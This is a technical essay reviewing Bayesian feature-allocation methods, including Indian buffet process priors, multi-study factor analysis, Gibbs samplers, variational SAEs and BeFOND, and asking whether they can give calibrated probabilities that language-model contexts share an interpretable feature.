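One drawback of the hierarchical beta process is that every frequency $\pi_{jk}$ is above zero, if only slightly, so the probability that a context shares a feature is undefined until the analyst decides how rare a feature must be to count as absent. For the feature with an overall frequency of 10 percent and $\kappa = 1$, the prior probability that a context lacks it is 49 percent if "absent" means on fewer than one token in 1,000, and 31 percent if it means fewer than one in 100,000. Using a threshold isn't unreasonable, since a feature that fires on French text only when the text quotes English arguably shouldn't count as a French feature.

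The posterior is also harder to work with than that of the plain beta process, because some counts that an analyst would observe in a one-level model are unobserved in a two-level model. James, Lee and Pandey (2024) identify this obstacle and describe the posterior in general form in *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes*.

### Contexts as the customers

Tetris gives a yes-or-no answer for each context. Its predecessor, which *Bayesian Multi-study Factor Analysis for High-throughput Biological Data* (2018) describes, had only two kinds of factor, those common to all studies and those specific to one. ("Factor" is the statistical term for a hidden variable that affects many measurements at once, and it plays the part of a feature.) A factor that English and French share but Chinese lacks would fit neither kind. Grabski, De Vito and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian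 Combinatorial Multi-Study Factor Analysis*, allow any subset of studies to share a factor. Their model for sample $i$ in study $s$ is

$$x_{is} = \Lambda A_s\, l_{is} + e_{is}, \qquad l_{is} \sim N(0, I), \qquad e_{is} \sim N(0, \Psi_s).$$

For a language model, a study would be a context and a sample would be the activation on one token. Each column of $\Lambda$ is the direction of one factor, $l_{is}$ holds the strengths of the factors on that token, and $e_{is}$ is noise, with a separate variance for each entry of the activation in each context. $A_s$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that switches each factor on or off for the whole context. Stacking these diagonals gives a matrix $\mathcal{A}$ with a row for each context and a column for each factor. This matrix has an IBP prior, so the customers at the buffet are now contexts instead of tokens.

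The first $S$ columns, where $S$ is the number of studies, are an exception. Grabski and colleagues fix them so that each study has one factor of its own, which can absorb the peculiarities of a particular laboratory. If the contexts were languages, the factor for French might absorb whatever marks a text as French, but it could also absorb a separate copy of a feature that French shares with other languages.

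The prior for the remaining columns is the two-parameter IBP. Because the IBP is exchangeable, any context can be treated as the last customer to arrive. If $m$ of the other contexts have a factor, the last one takes it with probability $m/(\beta+S-1)$, so the prior odds that it has the factor are

$$\frac{m}{\beta + S - 1 - m}.$$

With five contexts and $\beta = 1$, these odds are 1 to 4 if one other context has the factor and 4 to 1 if all four others do. On a logarithmic scale that is a range of 2.8 nats. (A nat is a unit of natural log odds, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

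The data then shift the odds. Let $E_i^{1}$ and $E_i^{0}$ be the squared errors on token $i$ with the factor switched on and off, weighted by the noise variances. Holding everything else in the model fixed, the posterior log odds are

$$\log\frac{m}{\beta+S-1-m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\big(E_i^{0} - E_i^{1}\big).$$

The sum covers every token in the context, so it can easily outweigh the prior. If the factor reduces the weighted error by only 0.1 per token, 1,000 tokens add 50 nats.

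Unlike an SAE, Tetris assumes that a factor's strength is normally distributed, so the strength is almost never zero and is negative half the time. A context with a negation factor would therefore use it on every token. Because of this assumption, the model describes each context only by its covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. This leaves some directions undetermined. If English and French share three factors that no other language has, rotating those three among themselves doesn't change the fit. Tetris could then identify the three-dimensional space that the two languages share, but could not identify one particular direction in it as negation. Grabski and colleagues deal with the rotation by grouping factors that appear in the same contexts and estimating each group's covariance as a whole.

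### Uncertainty about a whole matrix

The posterior for $\mathcal{A}$ is a large collection of sampled matrices, which may have different numbers of columns. To summarise them, Grabski and colleagues define the distance between two matrices as the smallest number of entry flips needed to turn one into the other, after aligning their columns as closely as possible. Their point estimate is the sampled matrix with the most other samples nearby. A 95 percent credible ball is the smallest ball around this estimate that contains more than 95 percent of the posterior.

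The ball shows how uncertain the sharing pattern is overall, but not which parts are uncertain. Suppose one matrix has a single negation factor for English and French, and another has a separate factor for each. If a missing column counts as a column of zeros, these matrices are two flips apart. When Grabski and colleagues choose the point estimate, they count two matrices as neighbours if they differ by at most $S$ flips, with a larger threshold if the samples are widely spread. With five contexts, two matrices that disagree about negation would count as neighbours even if they also disagreed about three other entries. An analyst interested in negation would do better to count the samples in which English and French share the factor. That requires recognising the same factor in every sample, which is hard if its direction changes from one sample to the next.

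### What the simulations scored

Grabski and colleagues tested Tetris on simulated data with a known sharing pattern. Most of the tests used four studies, with three factors shared by all four, one specific to each, and up to three shared by only the first two. They varied the number of samples and variables and the proportion of zeros in $\Lambda$. Another test used 16 studies, and in half of its settings the first eight shared a factor. They ran each setting ten times.

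Their score was the RV coefficient, which is 1 when two covariance matrices are proportional and falls towards 0 as they become less alike:

$$\mathrm{RV}(S,T) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S^\top T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S^\top S)\,\mathrm{tr}(T^\top T)}}.$$

Across the 27 settings in the main four-study test, Tetris's median score for a study's covariance was always above 0.75 and often much higher. Scores with 16 studies were similar. Tetris generally beat both its predecessor and separate analyses of each study, even though the separate analyses were given the true number of factors. But when the data were sparse and had many more samples than variables, Tetris did no better than the other methods, and in one such setting it did worse than the separate analyses. Language model data would usually have many more samples than variables, because tokens are easy to collect and an activation has only a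 few thousand entries.

However, a good covariance score is weak evidence about sharing. Replacing a factor that two studies share with a private copy in each, pointing in the same direction, doesn't change either study's covariance, so their scores stay the same. Grabski and colleagues also scored the covariance of an imaginary study that has every factor. That score does change, because the duplicated factor counts twice, but only slightly. With ten perpendicular factors of equal strength, duplicating one lowers the score from 1 to 0.965.

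The simulations do not test coverage, that is, whether 95 percent credible balls contain the true matrix about 95 percent of the time. The abstract of the journal version, *Bayesian combinatorial MultiStudy factor analysis* (Grabski and colleagues, 2023), mentions credible balls and extensive simulations but no coverage test. The journal version also adds a variant of Tetris that discovers the groups itself, which would be useful if nobody knew in advance how to divide text into contexts.

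Later simulations by another team counted factors, and Tetris often got the numbers wrong. Liang, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Multi-Study Factor Analysis*, generated 50 datasets for each of several scenarios, and three of the results bear on sharing:

- When all four studies shared exactly the same four factors, Tetris found 5.0 common factors on average, and almost none beyond those.
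- When the four factors differed slightly from study to study, it found only 1.3 common factors on average, along with between 5 and 12 others in each study.
- When each study also had a weak factor of its own, Tetris missed all of these factors in every dataset.

The case with slight differences is the closest to negation. Liang and colleagues describe each study's data as a common part plus a small study-specific part, so by their count there are still four common factors. Tetris mostly treated the slightly different versions as different factors. That is a defensible reading of the data, but an analyst would not want it if the differences were unimportant.

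### The BRCA result

Grabski and colleagues applied Tetris to gene expression in blood cells from 121 women at high risk of breast cancer. The women belonged to three groups: 37 had a BRCA1 mutation, 50 had a BRCA2 mutation, and 34, known as BRCAX, had a strong family history but neither mutation. The point estimate had 20 factors.

| Groups that have the factor | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
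| BRCA1 and BRCA2 only | 5 |
| BRCA2 and BRCAX only | 3 |
| BRCA1 and BRCAX only | 0 |
| One group only | 6 (2 for each group) |

About 7 percent of the matrices in the credible ball had a factor that only BRCA1 and BRCAX shared. This is the closest the study comes to a probability of sharing. The figure covers only the samples inside the ball, and it measures how often any such factor appears rather than how often a particular one does.

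The 7 percent should also be compared with the prior probability. At the default settings that Liang and colleagues give for Tetris, $\alpha = 1.25S$ and $\beta = 1$, the number of factors common to BRCA1 and BRCAX alone has a Poisson prior with mean $\alpha/6$, or 0.625, so the prior probability of at least one is 46 percent. If Grabski and colleagues used these settings, the data made the odds of such a factor about 11 times lower. That is fairly good evidence against one, though much less than the near-certainty that such models can produce.

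A second analysis of the same data may contain a duplicate factor. Grabski and colleagues split each group into women with and without breast cancer, making six groups, and Tetris found 24 factors. In the first analysis, the BRCA1 and BRCA2 groups shared a factor with a high weight on the gene EEF1A1. In the second, two factors closely resembled it. One had a correlation of 0.99 with the original and belonged to the women with cancer in both mutation groups. The other had a correlation of 0.92 and belonged only to BRCA2 carriers without cancer. The two new factors must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.85 with each other. Grabski and colleagues interpret them as a subtle biological difference between the groups. They could also be one factor that Tetris split in two, and we can learn little from the covariance scores in the simulations about how often that happens.

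### Merging identical columns

Neither the hierarchical beta process nor Tetris treats two nearly identical directions differently from any other pair. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya, 2026) raises this objection to the beta process and proposes a model that can declare two columns of a dictionary exactly equal. The model uses a Chinese restaurant process to sort the columns into groups. Columns in the same group are exact copies of one another, and each new group gets a fresh column from a base distribution. If the process has parameter $\alpha$, any two columns have a prior probability of $1/(1+\alpha)$ of being identical, or one in three when $\alpha = 2$. The base distribution sets 90 percent of a new column's entries to zero and draws the rest from a normal distribution, whose variance is called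 the slab variance.

The model clusters the columns of a single dictionary, so it doesn't distinguish between contexts. To compare languages, an analyst could give each language its own candidate columns and compute the probability that an English column and a French column are the same. This would be close to the probability that the two languages share a feature, which an SAE doesn't provide.

In two simulations, the model started with 30 candidate columns and correctly reduced them to the true number of factors, 5 in the first and 10 in the second. A popular alternative, which shrinks surplus columns towards zero without merging them, kept 13 and 22 columns. On real data from 97 breast tumours and 1,213 genes, all 50,000 posterior samples had eight distinct columns, so the 95 percent interval for the number of factors contained only the value 8.

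Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya checked how decisive the individual choices were. For each of the 30 candidate columns, they computed the log odds of keeping it in an existing cluster rather than giving it a new one. In all 30 snapshots of a test run, 25 columns had log odds above 10 nats (odds of 22,000 to 1) and the other five had log odds below −10.

These odds do not reflect how much the answer depends on the slab variance. The most common number of distinct columns was 8 with a variance of 1, 13 with 0.3, and 25 with 0.1. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya argue that the extra columns at 0.3 are mostly subdivisions of the original eight and artefacts of the sampler, but they also report that one matches a known pattern around the HER2 gene that has no counterpart among the eight. Independent runs also grouped the 30 candidates differently, although they found the same eight biological patterns.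 The differences in grouping matter little here because the candidates are arbitrary placeholders, but they would matter a great deal if each candidate were the direction of a particular SAE latent.

### One direction or two?

A simple calculation, which does not come from the literature, explains why merge decisions are so extreme. Suppose an analyst estimates the direction of negation once from English and once from French, which gives two vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$ with $d$ entries each. There are two hypotheses:

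- **Shared:** both vectors are noisy copies of one direction, $y_1 = w + e_1$ and $y_2 = w + e_2$.
- **Separate:** each vector has its own direction, $y_1 = w_1 + e_1$ and $y_2 = w_2 + e_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent.

Let all the entries be normal with mean zero, and let every entry of $y_1$ and $y_2$ have variance $v$. The true direction contributes a fraction $r$ of this variance, and noise contributes the rest. Each vector's expected length is then the same under both hypotheses. The hypotheses differ only in the correlation between matching entries, which is $r$ if the two vectors share a direction and 0 if each has its own.

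The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a single pair of matching entries $a$ and $b$, its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2) - \frac{a^2+b^2-2r\,ab}{2v(1-r^2)} + \frac{a^2+b^2}{2v}.$$

To get the total, add this up over all $d$ entries. If both vectors have their expected squared length, $dv$, and the cosine between them is $c$, then the sum of $a^2$ is $dv$, the sum of $b^2$ is $dv$, and the sum of $ab$ is $c\,dv$. The total simplifies to

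$$\log \mathrm{BF} = d\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2) + \frac{rc - r^2}{1-r^2}\right].$$

Positive values favour a shared direction. The factor $d$ is the most important part of the formula because each entry of the activation counts as a separate piece of evidence, and a language model's activations have thousands of entries.

For $d = 2{,}304$, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and $r = 0.9$, the log Bayes factor changes sign at a cosine of about 0.725, and each additional 0.001 of cosine adds 10.9 nats to it. The last column of the table assumes even prior odds.

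| Cosine | Log Bayes factor (nats) | Probability that the direction is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.640 | −924 | less than $10^{-400}$ |
| 0.724 | −7.6 | 0.0005 |
| 0.725 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.726 | 14.2 | 0.9999993 |
| 0.820 | 1,040 | more than $1 - 10^{-450}$ |

The probability is between 5 and 95 percent only for cosines in an interval about 0.0005 wide. The cosines that Nguyen and colleagues measured between negation directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, so almost all such values would give a probability indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Activations may vary mainly along a few dimensions, which would reduce the effective value of $d$, but even with $d = 100$ the interval would be only about 0.012 wide.

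The prior has almost no influence on whether contexts count as sharing a feature. With five contexts and $\beta = 1$, Tetris's prior odds range over 2.8 nats, which is equivalent to changing the cosine by 0.00025. At a cosine of 0.725, the probability of sharing is 0.87 under the most sceptical of these priors and 0.99 under the most favourable. At 0.64 or 0.82, no reasonable prior changes the result. The IBP is useful because it lets any subset of contexts share a feature, but when contexts have similar directions, the likelihood determines whether they count as sharing one.

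The likelihood in turn depends on $r$, which the analyst has to supply or estimate. If $r$ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the cut-off falls from 0.725 to 0.570, and a cosine of 0.64 goes from counting against a shared direction by 924 nats to favouring one by 358, so the two values of $r$ give opposite answers that each look practically certain. Estimating the direction twice from different sentences in the same language would help to settle the value of $r$, because the expected cosine between the two estimates is about $r$. Knowing $r$ would not solve the more basic problem that both hypotheses can fit the data badly. With $r = 0.9$, a shared direction should give a cosine within about 0.01 of 0.9, and two independent directions should give one within about 0.05 of zero. A cosine of 0.64 is extremely improbable under either hypothesis, but the Bayes factor doesn't show this because it only measures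 how well one fits relative to the other.

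## How is the posterior computed, and has this been done for a language model?

The calculations so far assumed that the analyst knew either the allocation or the directions. In practice, the analyst has only the activations and must infer both. With 1,000 tokens and 20 features, there are $2^{20{,}000}$ possible allocations, too many to enumerate. Statisticians therefore either draw samples from the posterior or approximate it with a simpler distribution.

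### One sweep of a Gibbs sampler

Gibbs sampling draws a new value for one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. After enough sweeps through the unknowns, the states that the sampler visits are samples from the posterior. Doshi-Velez (2009), in *The Indian Buffet Process: Scalable Inference and Extensions*, describes the steps for the linear-Gaussian model, the simplest model of how features produce data:

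$$x_i = \sum_k z_{ik}\,w_k + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation on token $i$, $w_k$ is the vector that feature $k$ adds, and $e_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. In this model, each feature is either on or off, and it adds the same vector whenever it is on. Letting its strength vary would add another step to each sweep.

The sampler begins with the existing entries of $Z$. As in Tetris, the row being updated plays the last customer at the buffet, so token $i$ has feature $k$ with prior probability $m/N$, where $m$ is the number of other tokens that have it. The data enter through the part of the activation that the token's other features leave unexplained, $\rho = x_i - \sum_{j \neq k} z_{ij} w_j$. The log odds that the token has the feature are

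$$\log\frac{m}{N-m} + \frac{\rho \cdot w_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_k \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The sampler draws a 1 with the corresponding probability instead of always taking the more probable value. Suppose 99 of the other 999 tokens have a negation feature whose vector has length $10\sigma$. The prior then contributes −2.2 nats to the log odds, and the data contribute about 50 nats if the token is negated and about −50 if it isn't, give or take 10. If a similar feature is already on, less of the activation remains unexplained and the log odds fall, which statisticians call explaining away.

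The sampler then considers adding features that no other token has. Their number has a Poisson prior with mean $\alpha/N$, which is 0.064 for $\alpha = 64$ and 1,000 tokens. The simplest way to give each new feature a vector is to draw one at random from its prior and accept or reject it according to the fit, but this almost never works in high dimensions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the missing feature's vector, so adding a random vector of length $10\sigma$ typically worsens the fit by about 50 nats. Doshi-Velez found that the sampler usually explores faster if it averages over all possible vectors, which the linear-Gaussian model allows in closed form. Even then, one token in this example provides only 2 nats of evidence for a missing feature, which raises the odds of adding a new one from about 1:44 to about 1:5. Once the vector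 is known, a token provides about 50 nats.

Finally, the sampler redraws the vectors. Given the allocation, this is linear regression with a normal prior. If the rows of $X$ are the activations and $\sigma_w^2$ is the prior variance of a vector's entries, the posterior mean of all the vectors is

$$\Big(Z^\top Z + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_w^2} I\Big)^{-1} Z^\top X,$$

and $\sigma^2$ times the same inverse matrix gives the covariance. A feature on 100 tokens that rarely coincides with other features has an error of about $\sigma/10$ in each entry. Over 2,304 entries these errors form a vector of length $4.8\sigma$, so the estimate has a cosine of about 0.90 with the truth. Two such estimates from separate sets of tokens would have a cosine of only about 0.81 with each other, even though the underlying vector is the same.

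After many sweeps, the analyst can estimate the probability that two contexts share a feature by counting the samples in which they do. If negated English and negated French tokens share a feature in 700 of 1,000 samples, the estimate is 0.7.

### What a sweep costs

Doshi-Velez compares three versions of the sampler, which differ mainly in how they treat the feature vectors. In the table, $K$ is the number of features and $D$ the number of entries in an activation. The last column assumes a million tokens, 16,384 features and 2,304 entries, and ignores constant factors.

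| Sampler | Treatment of the vectors | Operations per sweep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Averages over them | $N^3(K^2 + KD)$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Uncollapsed | Uses one sampled value | $NDK^2$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Accelerated | Keeps their normal posterior | $N(K^2 + KD)$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |

The collapsed version, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced, is slow because averaging over the vectors makes every entry of $Z$ depend on every token. Doshi-Velez's accelerated version stores the posterior over the vectors and updates it as the allocation changes, so it samples from the same distribution without revisiting all the data.

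One pass of an SAE's encoder over the same tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and one sweep of the accelerated sampler takes only about eight times as many. The bigger obstacle is that each sweep has to update 16 billion entries one after another, and the sampler needs many sweeps. On simulated data with only 10 dimensions, Doshi-Velez needed about 50 sweeps for each effectively independent sample.

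The largest datasets in these tests were 10,000 slices of a piano recording with 161 measurements each, and 2,600 photographs of faces with 1,598 pixels each. The accelerated sampler finished each run in under two hours, while the collapsed sampler often could not finish one sweep of the larger datasets in 150 hours. The thesis also introduces a parallel sampler and a variational method. Together, the three methods raised the number of observations the IBP could handle from a few hundred to 100,000. By comparison, Google trained its largest public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on billions of tokens.

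### Why chains get stuck

In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, with 100 negated English and 100 negated French ones, the sampler might mistakenly split negation into two copies with the same vector, one for each language. Merging the copies would fit the data equally well and is far more probable under the plain IBP. But the sampler changes only one entry at a time. To move a French token to the English copy, it must either remove the French copy from that token first, which leaves the negation unexplained, or add the English copy first, which counts the negation twice.

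Either step worsens the fit by about 50 nats if the vector has length $10\sigma$. The more probable of the two has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-21}$, and the sampler would have to take such a step for each of the 100 French tokens. A length of $10\sigma$ is small compared with the noise, which typically has a length of $48\sigma$ in 2,304 dimensions.

Split and merge moves can change many entries at once. A merge combines two features, and a split divides one feature's tokens between two new ones. A random split has about a $10^{-60}$ chance of putting 200 tokens on the correct sides. Doshi-Velez reports that simple splits and merges rarely succeed when there are many dimensions and the features are distinct. A better proposal applies a few Gibbs updates to each split before the sampler accepts or rejects it. Another remedy, parallel tempering, runs extra chains on flattened versions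 of the posterior and exchanges states between chains.

A stuck sampler gives misleading probabilities of sharing. Its estimate is 0 if it starts with two copies of a feature and never merges them, and 1 if it starts with one feature and never splits it. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal the problem, but the fraction of chains that end in each state depends on where they started, so it isn't a posterior probability.

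### Approximations and the width of the posterior

Particle filtering avoids some of these traps by adding tokens one at a time. It keeps many candidate allocations, called particles, and draws a row for the new token in each one from the IBP. It then copies the particles that fit the data well and discards those that don't. This has made inference orders of magnitude faster on some problems. But Doshi-Velez found that the method often needs many particles when there are many observations or dimensions, because rows drawn from the prior rarely fit the data.

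Repeated copying also makes the approximate posterior too narrow. After many tokens, the surviving particles tend to descend from one early ancestor, so they assign the same features to the early tokens even where the data leave those features uncertain. Particle Gibbs runs the filter inside a Gibbs sampler and always keeps the current state as one of the particles. It targets the exact posterior, but with too few particles its state hardly changes between iterations.

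Streaming methods use the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next, so they can handle data too large to store. But if the method never revisits the allocation of an early batch, any mistakes in that allocation persist, and later results don't reflect how uncertain it was.

Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family. The usual choice, called mean-field, gives every entry of $Z$ its own independent probability. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation $q$ to the posterior,

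$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}.$$

This is large when $q$ gives probability to allocations with almost no posterior probability. The penalty for leaving out allocations that are plausible under the posterior is much smaller, so the approximation tends to be too narrow.

Duplicate features show how serious this can be. Suppose a dictionary has two identical negation vectors of length $10\sigma$, and a token is negated. Exactly one copy should be on, but the data can't determine which, so each has a posterior probability of about 0.5. If the copies were treated as independent, each with probability 0.5, half the probability would go to both or neither being on, and both cases fit the data badly. The closest mean-field approximation instead gives one copy a probability of almost 1 and the other almost 0, and which copy gets the 1 depends on the starting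 values. An analyst who took these probabilities at face value would be almost certain which copy is on, even though the data don't favor either.

A structured approximation that treats the two copies jointly would recover the 0.5. But we would have to know which latents to treat jointly, and a dictionary of 524,288 latents has about 137 billion pairs.

### Sparse autoencoders as point estimates

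There does not appear to be a published study that fits an Indian buffet process to a language model's activations, although it is hard to be certain that none exists. SAE training does resemble Bayesian inference in one respect. Suppose that the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and that each latent's strength has an exponential prior with rate $\gamma$. The negative logarithm of the joint probability of an activation $x$ and its code $z$ is then, up to a constant,

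$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\gamma \sum_j z_j\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the standard SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\gamma$. Minimising it over $z$ therefore finds the single most probable code, which the encoder learns to predict in one pass. The implied prior is crude because, as *Priors in Time* (2025) points out, it treats a latent's values on successive tokens as independent.

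We can't tell from the most probable code how probable it is. Computing the full posterior under the same prior wouldn't help, because an exponential distribution gives zero probability to a strength of exactly zero. Every feature would be present on every token with probability 1, usually at a tiny strength. To get a useful probability of presence, we need a prior that gives positive probability to a feature being absent, as the IBP does.

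### Adding a posterior to the encoder

One way to get uncertainty from an SAE is to have its encoder output a distribution for each latent instead of a number. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) tested the standard version of this on a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active on each token. The encoder gives each latent a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Training draws a value from each distribution, keeps the 256 largest in magnitude, and penalises the KL divergence of the distributions from a standard normal prior.

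The released code fixes the variance at 1 and adds no noise to the encoder's means. The KL penalty is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2$, so the model is an ordinary SAE with a penalty on squared activations and has no posterior in any useful sense. Baker and Li confirmed this equivalence by training both versions with 13 seeds each. The results differed greatly until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the decoder's initial scale, after which they could detect no difference.

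The squared penalty favors duplicate latents, which is awkward for anyone studying duplicates. If one latent carries a contribution of size $c$, the penalty is $c^2$, but if two latents with the same direction carry half each, it is only $c^2/2$. The standard SAE penalty is the same in both cases.

When Baker and Li learned the variances and turned sampling on, the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell from 90 percent to 33 percent. Removing the KL penalty raised this only to 35 percent, so almost all of the drop came from the sampling. In an ordinary SAE of the same size, the 256th and 257th largest latent values typically differ by about 0.0001, but the smallest noise the variational version allows has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise therefore largely determines which latents the SAE selects. In one trained model, two passes over the same token shared about 50 of their 256 selected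 latents, compared with 32 for random selections.

JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, selected latents more consistently, but at high noise levels they could not keep the number of active latents near its target. Even the lowest noise level reduced the variance they reconstructed from 92 percent without noise to 78 percent.

This failure is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because it is specific to adding normal noise before a hard selection, and Baker and Li tested it on only one small model, at one layer. Their design puts a probability distribution on how strong a latent is, while a separate rule decides whether it is present. To answer questions about sharing, we need a probability that the latent is present. Baker and Li suggest moving the noise into the selection itself, or using a prior that gives some probability to a strength of exactly zero.

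### A limit on one-pass encoders

Even if a model has the right kind of prior, a standard SAE encoder usually can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present. Most SAE encoders compute each latent by taking one weighted sum of the activation's entries and applying a fixed function such as ReLU. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proved that such an encoder can't output this probability exactly if any other vector in the dictionary is neither perpendicular nor parallel to the feature's vector. This condition holds for every feature in almost every dictionary.

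Their example has two possible causes of a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, and a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. Both readings have noise with a standard deviation of 1.05, and each cause has a prior probability of 0.1. The lawn reads 2, which either cause would explain. A roof reading of 1.5 is halfway between the dry and wet values, so it is no evidence for or against rain, while a reading of 3 is strong evidence for rain. The second row of the table is the best mean-field approximation, and the third is the best encoder with one projection per cause that the team could find numerically.

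| Method | Rain, roof at 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof at 1.5 | Rain, roof at 3 | Sprinkler, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| Mean-field | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| One projection | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

The roof gives no direct evidence about the sprinkler, but a wet roof makes the sprinkler much less probable because rain now explains the lawn. The exact log odds show why one projection can't capture this. Scale the readings so that the noise has variance 1, and let $a_i$ be the log odds of cause $i$ if the other cause were absent:

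$$a_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2.$$

The true log odds of cause 1 are then

$$a_1 + \log\frac{1 + e^{a_2 - w_1 \cdot w_2}}{1 + e^{a_2}}.$$

The second term corrects for the other cause. It is close to zero when cause 2 is clearly absent and close to $-w_1 \cdot w_2$, or −3.6 nats in this example, when cause 2 is clearly present. When the presence of cause 2 is uncertain, the term varies with $a_2$, which depends on a different combination of the readings. An encoder with one projection for cause 1 uses only one fixed combination of the readings, so it can't make this correction.

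The theorem covers ReLU SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and several other popular designs. It does not cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, because whether one of their latents fires depends on all the others. The proof also assumes that the true dictionary is known, and that features are independent and either on or off.

An analyst could still get calibrated probabilities from a single projection by estimating how often the feature is present at each output value. These probabilities would be calibrated on similar data, as the prior alone was in the example with 100 candidate features, but they would ignore some of the evidence. The best mean-field approximation is closer to the exact posterior, with an average KL divergence of 0.009 nats, compared with 0.022 for the best single projection.

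But the mean-field approximation also introduces errors. With the roof at 1.5, the exact posterior assigns 57 percent probability to exactly one cause, 42 percent to neither and 0.5 percent to both. Multiplying the mean-field probabilities gives 35, 59 and 5 percent. This overstates the probability of both causes tenfold because it treats them as independent, when either one makes the other unnecessary. With a wet roof, the approximation is also overconfident, giving odds of 50 to 1 against the sprinkler when the correct odds are 29 to 1.

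### BeFOND

BeFOND, built by Vafaii and colleagues, is the closest existing system to a Bayesian feature allocation model of a language model's activations. Each latent is either on or off, with its own prior probability $\pi_i$, and the activation is the sum of the active latents' vectors plus normal noise. This is the linear-Gaussian model with a fixed number of features instead of an IBP prior. For each activation, BeFOND computes the probability that each latent is on by repeated updates rather than with an encoder.

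BeFOND uses a mean-field approximation in which latent $i$ is on with probability $q_i$ and log odds $u_i$. If the noise variance is the same in every entry, the log odds change according to

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \frac{w_i \cdot \big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} q_j w_j\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} - \beta\Big(u_i - \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}\Big).$$

The first term measures how well the latent explains what the other latents leave unexplained. The second pulls the log odds back towards the prior with strength $\beta$. When $\beta = 1$ and the updates have converged, the log odds have the same form as in the Gibbs sampler's update of an existing entry. BeFOND replaces the count ratio $m/(N-m)$ with learned prior odds, and the other latents' sampled zeros and ones with probabilities. It therefore includes explaining away but does no sampling, which avoids the problem Baker and Li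 found.

BeFOND also rescales the updates to the dictionary during training. With ordinary gradient descent, a feature's vector is learned at a rate proportional to how often the feature occurs, so a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 is learned a thousand times more slowly than one that occurs on one token in ten. The rescaling removes this difference exactly under idealised conditions. This could help when comparing contexts, because a feature specific to a language that is scarce in the training text will be rare overall. On synthetic data with known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of features better than the alternatives.

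Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They evaluated it on RAVEL, a benchmark of targeted editing, and on sparse probing. RAVEL tests whether changing a few latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other attributes. Sparse probing tests how accurately one or five latents can classify texts by concept. The table gives results for dictionaries with 524,288 latents.

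| Method | Training tokens | RAVEL | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 50 million | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Google's JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.756 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| Mean-field with standard training | 50 million | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.786 |

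BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes. BeFOND has a large lead on RAVEL because it changes the target attribute more often and disturbs the others less. Its lead in probing is small with one latent and almost disappears with five. The method in the last row of the table also infers a mean-field posterior by repeated updates, yet it did worse than the ordinary SAEs. Approximate posterior probabilities are evidently not enough to produce good latents, and the way BeFOND learns its dictionary probably accounts for much of its gain.

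The improvement comes with much slower training. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, BeFOND took 989 seconds to train on a million tokens at this size, while BatchTopK took 70. At that rate, the full 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours with BeFOND and one hour with BatchTopK.

### What BeFOND's probabilities mean

RAVEL and sparse probing measure how useful the latents are, but not whether their probabilities are right. The evaluation sets every probability below 0.5 to zero, and Vafaii and colleagues report no calibration test. Their rain-and-sprinkler comparison is the closest to one, but it has only two latents, a known dictionary and data that match the model exactly.

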